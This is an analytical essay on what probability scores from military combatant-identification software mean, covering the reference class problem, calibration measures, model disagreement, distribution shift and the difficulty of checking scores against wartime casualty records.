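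Bayesians attach probability to individual events, as a degree of belief given some evidence. Degrees of belief are usually explained as bets. An analyst whose degree of belief is 0.73 would consider 73 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the man is a combatant. The bet makes sense even though his status is already fixed, just as a player who has not seen a face-down card can sensibly bet at three to one that it is not a diamond. On this view, the number depends on who is betting, so two analysts with different files could hold 0.73 and 0.20 about the same man without either making a mistake.

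A program does not bet, so its score becomes a degree of belief only when somebody adopts it. According to Dawid, an analyst should adopt an expert's probability if the expert started from the same opinions as the analyst and has since seen more evidence. An analyst who knows something relevant that is missing from the program's data, such as the man's job, has no reason to adopt its score unchanged, even if the program has processed a million phone records.

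The Bayesian Bruno de Finetti showed how the two views can agree. Suppose the analyst sees no reason to distinguish between the members of a very large group, so their order on a list makes no difference to her. If she then learns that 73 per cent of them are combatants, her degree of belief that any one of them is a combatant should be 0.73. This holds only while she knows nothing relevant that sets that person apart from the others. In Dawid's example, a class's failure rate is a good estimate of a student's chance of failing until the teacher learns that the student is particularly bright.

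The philosopher Karl Popper championed the propensity view, in which a probability is a tendency in the world itself. For example, arsenic tends to kill, and a certain coin tossed in a certain way tends to land heads. This view suits events that are still open, such as whether a man will fire on a patrol tomorrow. It suits membership less well, because whatever drew the man towards the group or away from it has already had its effect. A defender could reply that the tendency belongs to the recruitment process, which turned 73 per cent of young men in his position into fighters, but the figure would then describe the process rather than the man. Dawid adds that the theory gives little guidance on how to measure a propensity, except by counting frequencies.

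### One man in five groups

Under all three views, the analyst in practice relies on counts of similar people, and "similar" can mean many things. Suppose an army knows which of a city's 100,000 adults are combatants, and uses counts from that city to score a man in a similar city nearby. He belongs to every group in this invented table.

| Group | People | Combatants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2 per cent |
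| Men aged 18 to 40 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 9 per cent |
| People who changed phones three times in a year and rang a number on a watch list | 300 | 219 | 73 per cent |
| Ambulance drivers | 50 | 1 | 2 per cent |
| Ambulance drivers with that phone record | 4 | 1 | 25 per cent |

Every row is correct, yet the man's score could be 0.02, 0.09, 0.25 or 0.73. This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, the frequency of combatants differs between them, and the counts do not show which group to use. The man's job seems to explain his phone record, since ambulance drivers lose phones under fire and take calls about wounded fighters. But an armed group might also recruit ambulance drivers because they can pass checkpoints. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge of the city as well as the counts.

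An old remedy is to use the narrowest group that still has enough cases. The narrowest group in the table has four people, and one more combatant among them would have raised the share from 25 to 50 per cent. Adding the man's street, age and relatives would shrink the group further, until he was the only person in it. Dawid finds little evidence that the frequency would settle at a stable value as the description becomes more detailed. Even a coin toss might have a probability of 0 or 1, given enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air.

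The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects Bayesians and propensity theorists as well as frequentists. Bayesians meet a version of it when they choose a prior, and propensity theorists when they say which features of a situation carry the tendency. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. A probability of 0.73 given the phone record then doesn't conflict with one of 0.02 given the job, because they are conditional on different facts. He concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to act on.

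More data would not reveal a separate probability for each person either. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare two imaginary climates. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God chose half the days at random before time began, making rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The rainfall records would look the same. Likewise, the data would look the same whether the 300 people with the suspicious phone record each had a probability of 0.73, or 219 had a probability of 1 and the other 81 a probability of 0. Imrey and Dawid make the same point about prisoners in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015). A group's risk is the average of its members' risks, and the outcomes cannot fully determine the individual risks.

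Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against frequencies in groups. If two forecasters use the same information, and both pass every test that can be built from it, their forecasts must eventually converge. But either forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass, so the result doesn't determine the probability for any particular person. Dawid says "there are no such things" as objective individual risks, though forecasts that have passed many tests still deserve some trust.

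The converged values also depend on the information used. Suppose that one program uses only phone records, another uses phone records and jobs, and both use their information perfectly. Among people whom the first program scores at 0.73, the second program's scores will vary, perhaps from 0.25 for a driver to 0.80 for someone else, but they will average 0.73. Neither program is wrong, because each score is correct for the information behind it. A complete score would therefore name that information, as in "0.73 given these phone records", and an analyst who has better records should use them.

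### Getting every group right at once

Developers can avoid choosing a single group by requiring the scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, a standard called multicalibration that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. The scores must match the frequency of combatants among people with the suspicious phone record, and also among ambulance drivers. A program that regularly scored ambulance drivers too high would fail, even if its scores were right on average.

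The groups have to be large enough for a reliable count. If they included single people, only a program that gave every combatant 1 and every civilian 0 would pass. The man in the example is a driver with the suspicious phone record, and too few people fit that description for a reliable count. A program could give these drivers 0.05 or 0.25, and tiny changes to other people's scores would keep the averages at 73 per cent for the phone group and 2 per cent for drivers. Roth and colleagues note that two multicalibrated models can still disagree widely about individuals.

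### When one program gives 0.73 and another 0.41

Models that perform equally well overall often disagree about particular cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports an experiment in college admissions with two scoring models, neither of which was more lenient overall. The two models placed almost three-quarters of applicants in different tenths of the scale, some of them three or more tenths apart. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), pairs of leading language models with similar accuracy disagree on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice test questions, although the rate depends partly on how many answers each question offers.

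In a hypothetical case, Program A and Program B agree about everyone in a population except a group of 1,000 people, one of whom is a man a commander is interested in. A gives each person in the group a 0.73 probability of being a combatant, and B gives each 0.41. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, where a combatant counts as 1 and a civilian as 0, so a lower score is better. If 570 of the 1,000 are combatants, A is 0.16 above the true proportion and B is 0.16 below it, so both have a Brier score of about 0.271 on this group and the commander can't choose between them on accuracy.

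Roth and colleagues show that the disagreement itself can be used to improve the programs. Their procedure, Reconcile, works in rounds:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than a chosen margin, and separate the people whom A scores higher from the people whom B scores higher.
2. In each of these groups, compare each program's average score with the actual share of combatants. The two averages are far apart, so at least one of them must miss the actual share by half the gap or more.
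3. Take the program and group with the most serious error, allowing for the group's size, and shift that program's scores for the whole group by the amount of the error. Then start again.

With a margin of 0.05, Reconcile would move A's 0.73 down to 0.57 and B's 0.41 up to 0.57. Both programs' Brier scores on the group would improve from 0.271 to 0.245. Each correction improves a program's accuracy by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. By then the programs agree, within the margin, about all but a small, preset share of people. Two equally accurate programs that disagree about many people are therefore never the best available, because their disagreement can be used to improve at least one of them.

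The procedure also works on real data. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for civilian tasks such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. It never needed more than seven rounds, and it nearly always removed the disagreement completely. With more than two models, the result depended on the order in which they were reconciled. On one data set, the final squared error was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. An engineer's arbitrary choice of order could therefore still affect one man's score.

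Reconcile replaces two conflicting numbers with one, but it does not give the man's own probability. The shared 0.57 is still a proportion in a group of 1,000, of whom 570 are combatants and 430 are civilians. Roth and colleagues state explicitly that they guarantee agreement but do not guarantee that the agreed number is true.

The guarantee also has conditions that are hard to meet in war. Both sides must accept the same data, and the procedure needs fresh cases with known outcomes, drawn from the population the programs will score. The number of cases needed does not grow with the amount of detail about each person, but halving the share of people left in dispute takes roughly eight times as many. If the "outcomes" are labels from intelligence files, the programs' scores will agree on those labels, including any wrong ones.

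Two models can still differ about some people after they have been reconciled. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1 per cent for whom this happens. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to the person, and argue that this is practical because there are so few. But 1 per cent of a population may be a large share of a target list. In the earlier invented population of 100,000 adults, the software flagged 2,380 people. One per cent of that population is 1,000 people, and if all of them were on the list, the models would differ about 42 per cent of the proposed targets.

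Agreement between programs also does not show that they are accurate. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that several common training methods can produce models that nearly agree without any coordination, whether or not the models are accurate. Two programs that had found nothing useful in their data might both give every adult a score of 0.02. Shared training data can also lead programs to make the same mistakes, so a second program's 0.73 may add little evidence to the first.

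### "59 times out of 100"

*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a 2020 War on the Rocks essay by the pilot Daniel Eichler and the data engineer Ronald Thompson, opens with a soldier whose pocket-sized drone has found three men a kilometre ahead. An app gives the group a 59 per cent chance of being hostile, based on location, activity and appearance. It offers the soldier the choice of investigating further, passing the track to a larger drone or coordinating a strike. Eichler and Thompson want soldiers to learn what such figures mean, and they say this one means that "59 times out of 100 the group will be deemed hostile".

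Read literally, that describes 100 verdicts on one group. But an ordinary program that analyses the same footage 100 times will produce 0.59 every time. It would deem the group hostile every time if the threshold were 0.50 and never if it were 0.60. A system with some randomness in its answers might return "hostile" 59 times, but this would measure the system's consistency, since the men's allegiance is the same in every run.

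The essay compares the figure with forecasts of the 2016 American presidential election, in which Hillary Clinton won perhaps 70 of every 100 simulated contests. A forecaster can repeat a simulation, and the election had not yet happened. The comparison fits if "hostile" means that the men will attack the platoon, which may still be undecided, but it fits badly if "hostile" means that they belong to the enemy, because that is already true or false.

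A frequentist would correct the sentence to "of 100 groups that the app scores at 0.59, about 59 are hostile", which is true only if the app is calibrated. A Bayesian would say that, given what the drone recorded, the fair odds that this group is hostile are 59 to 41. Both versions drop the word "deemed" because the soldier needs to know whether the men are hostile, not whether the software will call them hostile.

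Even the corrected sentence is ambiguous, because a "hostile group" could mean that all three men are hostile or that at least one is. If each man had a 59 per cent chance of being hostile, independently of the others, there would be a 21 per cent chance that all three were hostile and a 93 per cent chance that at least one was. Men who walk together are probably on the same side more often than this calculation assumes, which would bring the two figures closer together. Whichever meaning the 59 per cent refers to, a strike on the group could kill all three men.

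## When does a score of 0.73 prove right 73 times in 100?

Calibration, the agreement between scores and frequencies, has a formal definition. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, define a two-category program as calibrated if, for every score *s*,

P(combatant | score = *s*) = *s*,

where the vertical bar means "given". A program whose scores match the frequencies at 0.73 but not at 0.95 is therefore not calibrated.

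Weather forecasters have made this kind of check for more than a century. The survey reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands by probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent (53 per cent of them), so those forecasts were a little low.

### Five score bands worked by hand

In this invented table, a program has scored 1,000 people whose true status the testers know.

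| Score band | People | Average score | Combatants | Share who are combatants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 48 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.73 | 61 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 150 | 0.94 | 120 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The 100 people scored between 0.6 and 0.8 have an average score of 0.73, but only 61 of them are combatants. The program is overconfident because its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low.

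A reliability diagram plots the share of combatants in each band against the average score. A calibrated program's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for the two highest bands fall below the diagonal, and those for the two lowest bands sit slightly above it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of people in each band:

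ECE = 0.50 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.14 = 0.056, or 5.6 per cent.

The ECE depends on how the testers choose the bands. If they put all 1,000 people into a single band, the average score would be 0.349 and the share of combatants 0.339. The ECE would then be only 0.01, because the errors at the two ends of the scale mostly cancel out.

Very narrow bands, by contrast, contain too few people for a reliable count. Even if 73 per cent of all people with a certain score are combatants, a random sample of 100 of those people could easily contain from 64 to 82 combatants. In *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities*, Salamon, Salamon and colleagues (2022) used two separate sets of images to test the same program for reading handwritten digits, with about 1,000 examples of each digit per set. The two sets gave visibly different results in many bands,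 purely by chance.

The Brier score, the average squared error used earlier to compare two programs, can be calculated without bands. If everyone in the table has the average score of their band, the program's Brier score is 0.163. Replacing each band's score with its true share of combatants would lower the Brier score only to 0.158, because combatants and civilians in the same band would still have the same score.

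Testers have many other measures to choose from. Lane (2025), writing at the British defence company QinetiQ, counts 82 major ones in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. So a supplier's claim that its scores are "well calibrated" means little unless the supplier names the measure and describes the test group.

### A calibrated program that finds nobody

A program that gave all 1,000 people in the table a score of 0.339, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not help an analyst tell them apart. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, make the same point about a program that always gives 0.5 when the two categories are equally common. Useful scores also need to lie close to 0 or 1, a property that statisticians call sharpness.

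The Brier score does reflect the difference. The program that gives everyone the base rate scores 0.224, which is worse than the overconfident program's 0.163, even though the overconfident program has the higher ECE.

A program can also have perfect discrimination, the ability to rank combatants above civilians, and still have very poor calibration. Suppose it gave every combatant 0.73 and every civilian 0.72. A threshold of 0.725 would separate the two groups without error, but 100 per cent of the people scored 0.73 would be combatants, and none of those scored 0.72 would be.

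The standard measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen combatant scores higher than a randomly chosen civilian, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the program that uses only 0.73 and 0.72, and 0.5 for the one that gives everyone the base rate. Engineers can easily recalibrate the first program's scores, but no adjustment could make the second program's scores distinguish combatants from civilians.

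### Why neural networks became overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-category tasks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed that this no longer held for the much larger networks of their day. They compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on a standard collection of photographs in 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53 per cent, against 4.85 per cent for the old one. Across their other tests of image and text classification, the ECE was typically between 4 and 10 per cent.

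Their explanation concerns the logarithmic penalty that training minimises. Once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the probabilities assigned to the correct classes. Raising one from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty for that example from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing its classification. High probabilities are harmless on the training examples, but the network also produces them on new examples, where it is wrong more often. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the penalty on those images rose. Deeper and wider networks tended to have higher calibration error, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

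Overconfidence persists in current models. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), an image classifier that distinguished vehicles from animals produced scores too close to 0 and 1.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a task that resembles combatant scoring in form. Six models judged whether each of 9,852 texts contained a certain type of error and gave a probability. Five were "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts, and the sixth was the general language model gpt-6-sol. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157 for gpt-6-sol, 0.187 for gpt-6-luna, a decision model from the same family, and between 0.083 and 0.136 for the other four. The figures are not fully comparable, because gpt-6-sol wrote out its own estimates while the decision models returned a probability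 for each verdict.

The distribution of errors matters more for anyone who uses confidence to decide what to check. In this test, gpt-6-sol gave 88 per cent of its verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9. A reviewer who checked only the other verdicts would have missed 69 per cent of its errors.

Liu and colleagues also found that the data set accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the model for only 15 per cent. A supplier's calibration figure from one kind of material is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model is calibrated on another.

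### Three ways to correct the scores

Engineers can correct a trained network's scores if they have labelled examples kept out of its training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the gap between the network's two raw outputs by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax step. For a score of 0.73, that gap is 0.995, the natural logarithm of the odds (0.73 ÷ 0.27). A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 0.497, which lowers the score to 0.62. The same temperature changes 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.27 to 0.38, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

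Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest average penalty on the held-out examples. For the network with an ECE of 16.53 per cent, this single number reduced the ECE to 1.26 per cent. The adjustment is often modest. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports fitted temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35 for two methods of classifying the pixels of an image. Those temperatures would change a score of 0.73 to 0.70 and 0.68.

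Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. If an army strikes the 100 highest-ranked people, it will strike the same people with or without the correction. With a fixed threshold of 0.70, however, a man whose score drops from 0.73 to 0.62 is no longer a proposed target.

Platt scaling multiplies the raw output by one fitted number and adds another. The second number lets engineers raise or lower all the scores together, which temperature scaling cannot do. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that if engineers apply the method to scores between 0 and 1 instead of raw outputs, its S-shaped curve fits overconfident scores poorly and can miscalibrate scores that were already calibrated.

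Isotonic regression replaces scores with the frequencies in the held-out data instead of fitting a fixed curve, while ensuring that a higher score never leads to a lower probability. Suppose 55 of 100 people with scores near 0.65 are combatants, but only 49 of 100 people with scores near 0.73. The method would merge the two groups and give everyone in them a probability of 0.52.

A more flexible method is not always better. Guo and colleagues found that isotonic regression reduced the 16.53 per cent error only to 4.99 per cent, and that a method with thousands of adjustable numbers increased it to 25.49 per cent. For *Classifier Calibration*, Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021) ran about 24,000 simulated experiments with computer security threat scores in mind. No method was best overall, but Platt scaling performed acceptably throughout.

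All these corrections depend on correct labels in the held-out data. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. In military use, that assumption often fails.

### Tests on radar, infrared and drone images

The studies closest to military use concern automatic target recognition, in which software finds or classifies objects in sensor images. Most of the work on radar images uses MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of military vehicles. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), MSTAR's standard training and test images show similar scenes, at downward radar angles only two degrees apart. Networks can learn the background along with the vehicle, so high accuracy on this test is weak evidence about performance elsewhere.

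*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a method that was trained on simulated radar images and had correctly classified almost 77 per cent of real ones. The simulated vehicles in that test closely matched the real ones. When the match was looser, as it would be for an enemy's equipment, accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points.

*Improved explainability through uncertainty estimation in automatic target recognition of SAR images*, a 2021 University of Pretoria dissertation, compared an ordinary neural network with a Bayesian one, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. The ordinary network was more accurate (96.8 per cent against 93.1), but it remained overconfident on data unlike the training images, while the Bayesian network's outputs indicated uncertainty. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the network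 whose confidence scores were less reliable on unfamiliar data.

Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, also say that deep-learning classifiers generally lack confidence estimates that reflect their performance. They recalibrated such classifiers with a small amount of measured radar data, then produced prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that leave out the true one at a rate the user chooses. For a man whose status was unclear, a combatant-scoring program built this way would return "combatant or civilian" instead of 0.73.

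The most detailed of these studies, *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026), used 2,898 infrared images taken by drones from heights of 60 to 130 metres, in which a person typically fills less than a thousandth of the picture. The software draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. Without calibration training, the average gap between that score and how well the box fitted the person was between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how clearly people stood out from the background. A standard method of calibration training widened the gap to between 0.068 and 0.076.

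The method failed because it counts a box as correct only if it overlaps sufficiently with the true outline. The smallest people in the images are about four pixels wide and twelve high. A box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically is still visibly on such a person, but its overlap score is only 0.30, so the training treats it as an error and lowers the confidence. Zhang and Su replaced overlap with a distance-based measure, which reduced the calibration error compared with the standard method.

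They also cut people from some images and pasted them, pixel for pixel, into others. Moving people from scenes where people stood out poorly to scenes where they stood out well raised average confidence by 0.15, and the opposite move lowered it by 0.11, after allowing for the effect of pasting itself. The experiments were small, with 44 and 36 cases, but changes of that size would take a detection at 0.73 to 0.88 or 0.62 although nothing about the person had changed. The software in this study only detects whether a person is present. Determining whether that person is a combatant is harder, and a program that does so from drone images would inherit any detection errors.

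### From half-and-half data to a real town

A change in the base rate is the easiest to correct. Because combatants are rare, developers may train a program on equal numbers of combatants and civilians to give it enough examples of both. Suppose its scores are perfectly calibrated on this data. Then of every 100 people who score 0.73, 73 are combatants and 27 are civilians. Since the two groups are the same size, the score is 2.7 times as common among combatants as among civilians.

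Suppose the army uses the program in a town where 10 per cent of adults are combatants. The town has nine civilians for every combatant, so for every 73 combatants with this score there are 9 × 27 = 243 civilians with it. The probability that a person with this score is a combatant is 73 ÷ (73 + 243), or 23 per cent.

| Base rate in the town | Civilians scored 0.73 for every 73 combatants | Real meaning of a 0.73 score |
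|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 27 | 73 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 108 | 40 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 243 | 23 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 1,323 | 5 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 13,473 | 0.5 per cent |

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds in the town ÷ base-rate odds in the training data).

For a base rate of 2 per cent, the new odds are 2.70 × (1/49 ÷ 1), or about 0.055 to 1, a probability of 5 per cent. A person in that town would need a score of about 0.993 on the half-and-half scale to have a real probability of 73 per cent.

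Platt scaling can make this correction, because changing the base rate shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50 whatever the temperature, and in the town with 10 per cent combatants that score should become 0.10.

The rule requires an estimate of the new base rate, and when combatants are rare, the result is very sensitive to that estimate. If the army knows only that between 1 and 5 per cent of adults are combatants, a score of 0.73 could mean a probability anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent. The rule also assumes that combatants and civilians in the town each score as they did in the training data. Silva Filho and colleagues restrict their survey to cases like this, in which only the mix of categories or the costs of errors change.

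### Changes that the formula cannot repair

A change in people's behaviour can change the strength of the evidence. In the earlier hypothetical city, bombing reduced the likelihood ratio of frequent phone changes from 10 to 1.5. A program trained on peacetime data in which half the people were combatants would give a person with this habit a score of 0.91. Correcting for a base rate of 2 per cent would lower this to 17 per cent, but the true figure in wartime would be 3 per cent. The corrected score would be nearly six times too high, and no one could detect the error from the formula alone.

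New terrain and weather can have similar effects. Radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes they receive differ from those in training, according to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of software that finds objects in images, notes that a change of setting can make scores too high or too low, and that the error can vary with the type of object, its size and the region. A commander therefore cannot correct for unfamiliar terrain by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

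Recalibrating on new data helps only in part. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved an object detector's calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The corrected scores better reflected the added uncertainty, but recalibration could not restore the visual information lost to the fog.

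Things that belong to none of the program's categories cause even more trouble. *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2022) took networks trained to recognise three types of object and tested them on other types that were absent from their training data. An ideal network would have given each of the three labels a score of one third, but the average score for the chosen label was as high as 0.996. A program with only the labels "combatant" and "civilian" could give a similarly high score to a private security guard or a member of a neutral militia if its training data included nobody like them.

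An armed group, unlike fog or terrain, can respond to the software. If it learns which habits raise a score, it can drop them, and the program will then rely on habits found mostly among civilians. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks meant to make a system overconfident in wrong answers from those meant to make it so unsure of everything that its operators stop using it.

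Camouflage often simply lowers detectors' confidence in objects that are really there, an effect reported in *SeamCam* (2026). In *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), altered markings hid some uncrewed boats from camera software, but none of 420 attempts made a hostile boat look like a harmless one. Missing a target and mistaking its category are separate risks. Causing the second kind of error may be easier with people, since a man can lend his phone to someone else far more easily than a hostile boat can pass for a trawler.

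Tests with camouflage can also be easier than detection in war. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 303 images of military vehicles under foliage, netting and other camouflage. Most were ground-level close-ups, so the vehicles generally remained clearly visible.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that without precise calibration, a buyer cannot use a confidence threshold as a requirement for the software. The buyer should specify acceptable error rates instead, and engineers must find a suitable threshold each time they train or retrain the model. Otherwise, a software update could make a rule such as "flag nobody below 0.73" much looser without anyone changing the rule.

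### Good averages and bad scores

Even in the setting where testers checked it, a program with excellent average calibration can be badly wrong about the people who matter most. Suppose a program scores 100,000 adults, and its scores are perfect for 99,000 of them, nearly all of whom are obviously civilians. The other 1,000 people each have a score of 0.73, but only 300 of them are combatants, so the gap for this group is 0.43. Because the group is only 1 per cent of the population, the expected calibration error (ECE) is just 0.0043. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe an alternative, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any band, or 0.43 in this example.

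Many studies, including those of Guo and Liu and their colleagues, measure how often the chosen label is correct, counting all labels together. This can hide overconfidence in one label if the program is underconfident in another. A combatant score of 0.27 is equivalent to a confidence of 0.73 in "civilian". Suppose that 60 of 100 people scored 0.73 are combatants, and 86 of 100 people scored 0.27 are civilians. The program labels 146 of the 200 people correctly, or 73 per cent, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. But only 60 per cent of the people it labels "combatant" with a confidence of 0.73 are combatants.

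Separate counts for each label would reveal this. Salamon and colleagues insist on them after examining a program that sorts virus proteins into 11 classes. When the program assigned a protein to one particular class, it was right only 7 per cent of the time. Separate counts are also needed for different conditions. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports the calibration of satellite-image software separately for cloudy and cloud-free areas, and finds that some models were consistently overconfident under cloud.

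A combatant score that is accurate overall may be wrong for a particular community. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people have a score of 0.73 and 730 of them are combatants, so the score seems exactly right. But 900 of them are long-term residents, of whom 702, or 78 per cent, are combatants. The other 100 fled there from a bombed district, and they have lost phones and moved often, which resembles how fighters behave. Only 28 of them are combatants. A test for multicalibration would reveal the error only if the developers had defined displaced people as a group and had enough confirmed cases among them.

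## Can calibration be checked during a war?

To check calibration, testers need a representative sample of scored people, reliable evidence of whether each was a combatant, and enough cases to rule out luck. A large war can supply enough cases, but the sample and the evidence are much harder to get. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, although many of these were installations rather than people.

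### How many cases are enough

If testers measure a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

| Confirmed cases scored near 0.73 | Margin of error | Likely result if the score is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 points | 57 to 89 per cent |
| 100 | 9 points | 64 to 82 per cent |
| 300 | 5 points | 68 to 78 per cent |
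| 1,900 | 2 points | 71 to 75 per cent |

Testers need about 300 confirmed cases to measure, within five percentage points, how often people in one score band are combatants. Five bands could take 1,500 cases, and a separate check on displaced people would require more.

The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 people come from 30 families of ten, and in each family either everyone or nobody belongs to the armed group. The sample then contains only 30 independent cases, and the margin of error is 16 points.

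Medical researchers often test models on samples that are too small. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* describes 100 simulated tests of 100 covid-19 patients each. The model's probabilities were exactly right, but the calibration curves still varied by chance. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a rule of thumb that a test should include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. In a town where 2 per cent of adults are combatants, a random sample would need about 5,000 adults to include 100 combatants, and about 12,500 to include 250.

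A test of 300 cases can find no errors even if the true error rate is about 1 per cent. Suppose that testers run the software on 300 known civilians and it flags none of them. If the true false positive rate were 1 per cent and the cases were independent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The result is therefore just compatible with the 1 per cent rate that put 980 civilians on the list in the earlier invented population.

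### People below the threshold

An army has reason to investigate the people its software flags but seldom anyone else, which leaves a gap in its records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail courts as an example of a similar gap. Some courts use software to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what he or she would have done if released. Statisticians call the recorded outcomes "selective labels" because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

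The military problem is easier in one respect. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a man scored 0.40 either is or is not a member of the armed group, and an investigator might find out. Until someone investigates the people who were not flagged, the miss rate is unknown. In the earlier invented population, an army that perfectly investigated all 2,380 flagged people would find 1,400 combatants and know its precision. But its miss rate would be 30 per cent if it had failed to flag 600 combatants, and 81 per cent if it had failed to flag 6,000. A hand check of flagged people, such as the Israeli army reportedly made for Lavender, could not show which was true.

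Selection also distorts the results above the threshold, because analysts reject some of the proposed targets. In an invented example, 1,000 people have a score of 0.73, but only 600 are combatants. Analysts use other intelligence to approve 500 people, of whom 400 are combatants. If the army later checks only the approved people, it will find that 80 per cent were combatants and conclude that 0.73 was too low, when it was too high.

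Statistical methods can fill such gaps only by making assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that the data alone do not determine error measures that depend on the missing outcomes. It therefore substitutes a model's estimates for those outcomes. An army that did this would be checking one model's estimates against another's. Ignoring the gap can be worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who keep retraining a model on the cases they accepted. The retrained model can be arbitrarily far from the one they would settle on if they could see every outcome.

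### Deciding what the dead were

Even for people the army has attacked, the label may be wrong. On 1 April 2018 an American airstrike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command announced the next day that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, The Intercept (2019) reported. A tester who relied on the first announcement would have recorded five combatants.

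Investigators often cannot reach the site, and fighters without uniforms look like civilians even after death. Families may have reasons to deny that a relative was a fighter, and an armed group may have reasons to say he was. Casualty counts therefore depend heavily on whose evidence the counter accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of American actions since 2007, lists 5 civilian deaths confirmed by US forces, 91 to 167 in Airwars' own estimate and 244 to 407 in local reports.

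Corrections can take a year or more, and many cases are never corrected. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) concerns attacks in Yemen in 2025 that the Pentagon acknowledged in a report to Congress the following year, after Airwars had documented the campaign strike by strike. A 2020 study, cited in an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, found that most incidents of civilian casualties in America's wars after 2001 had not been investigated.

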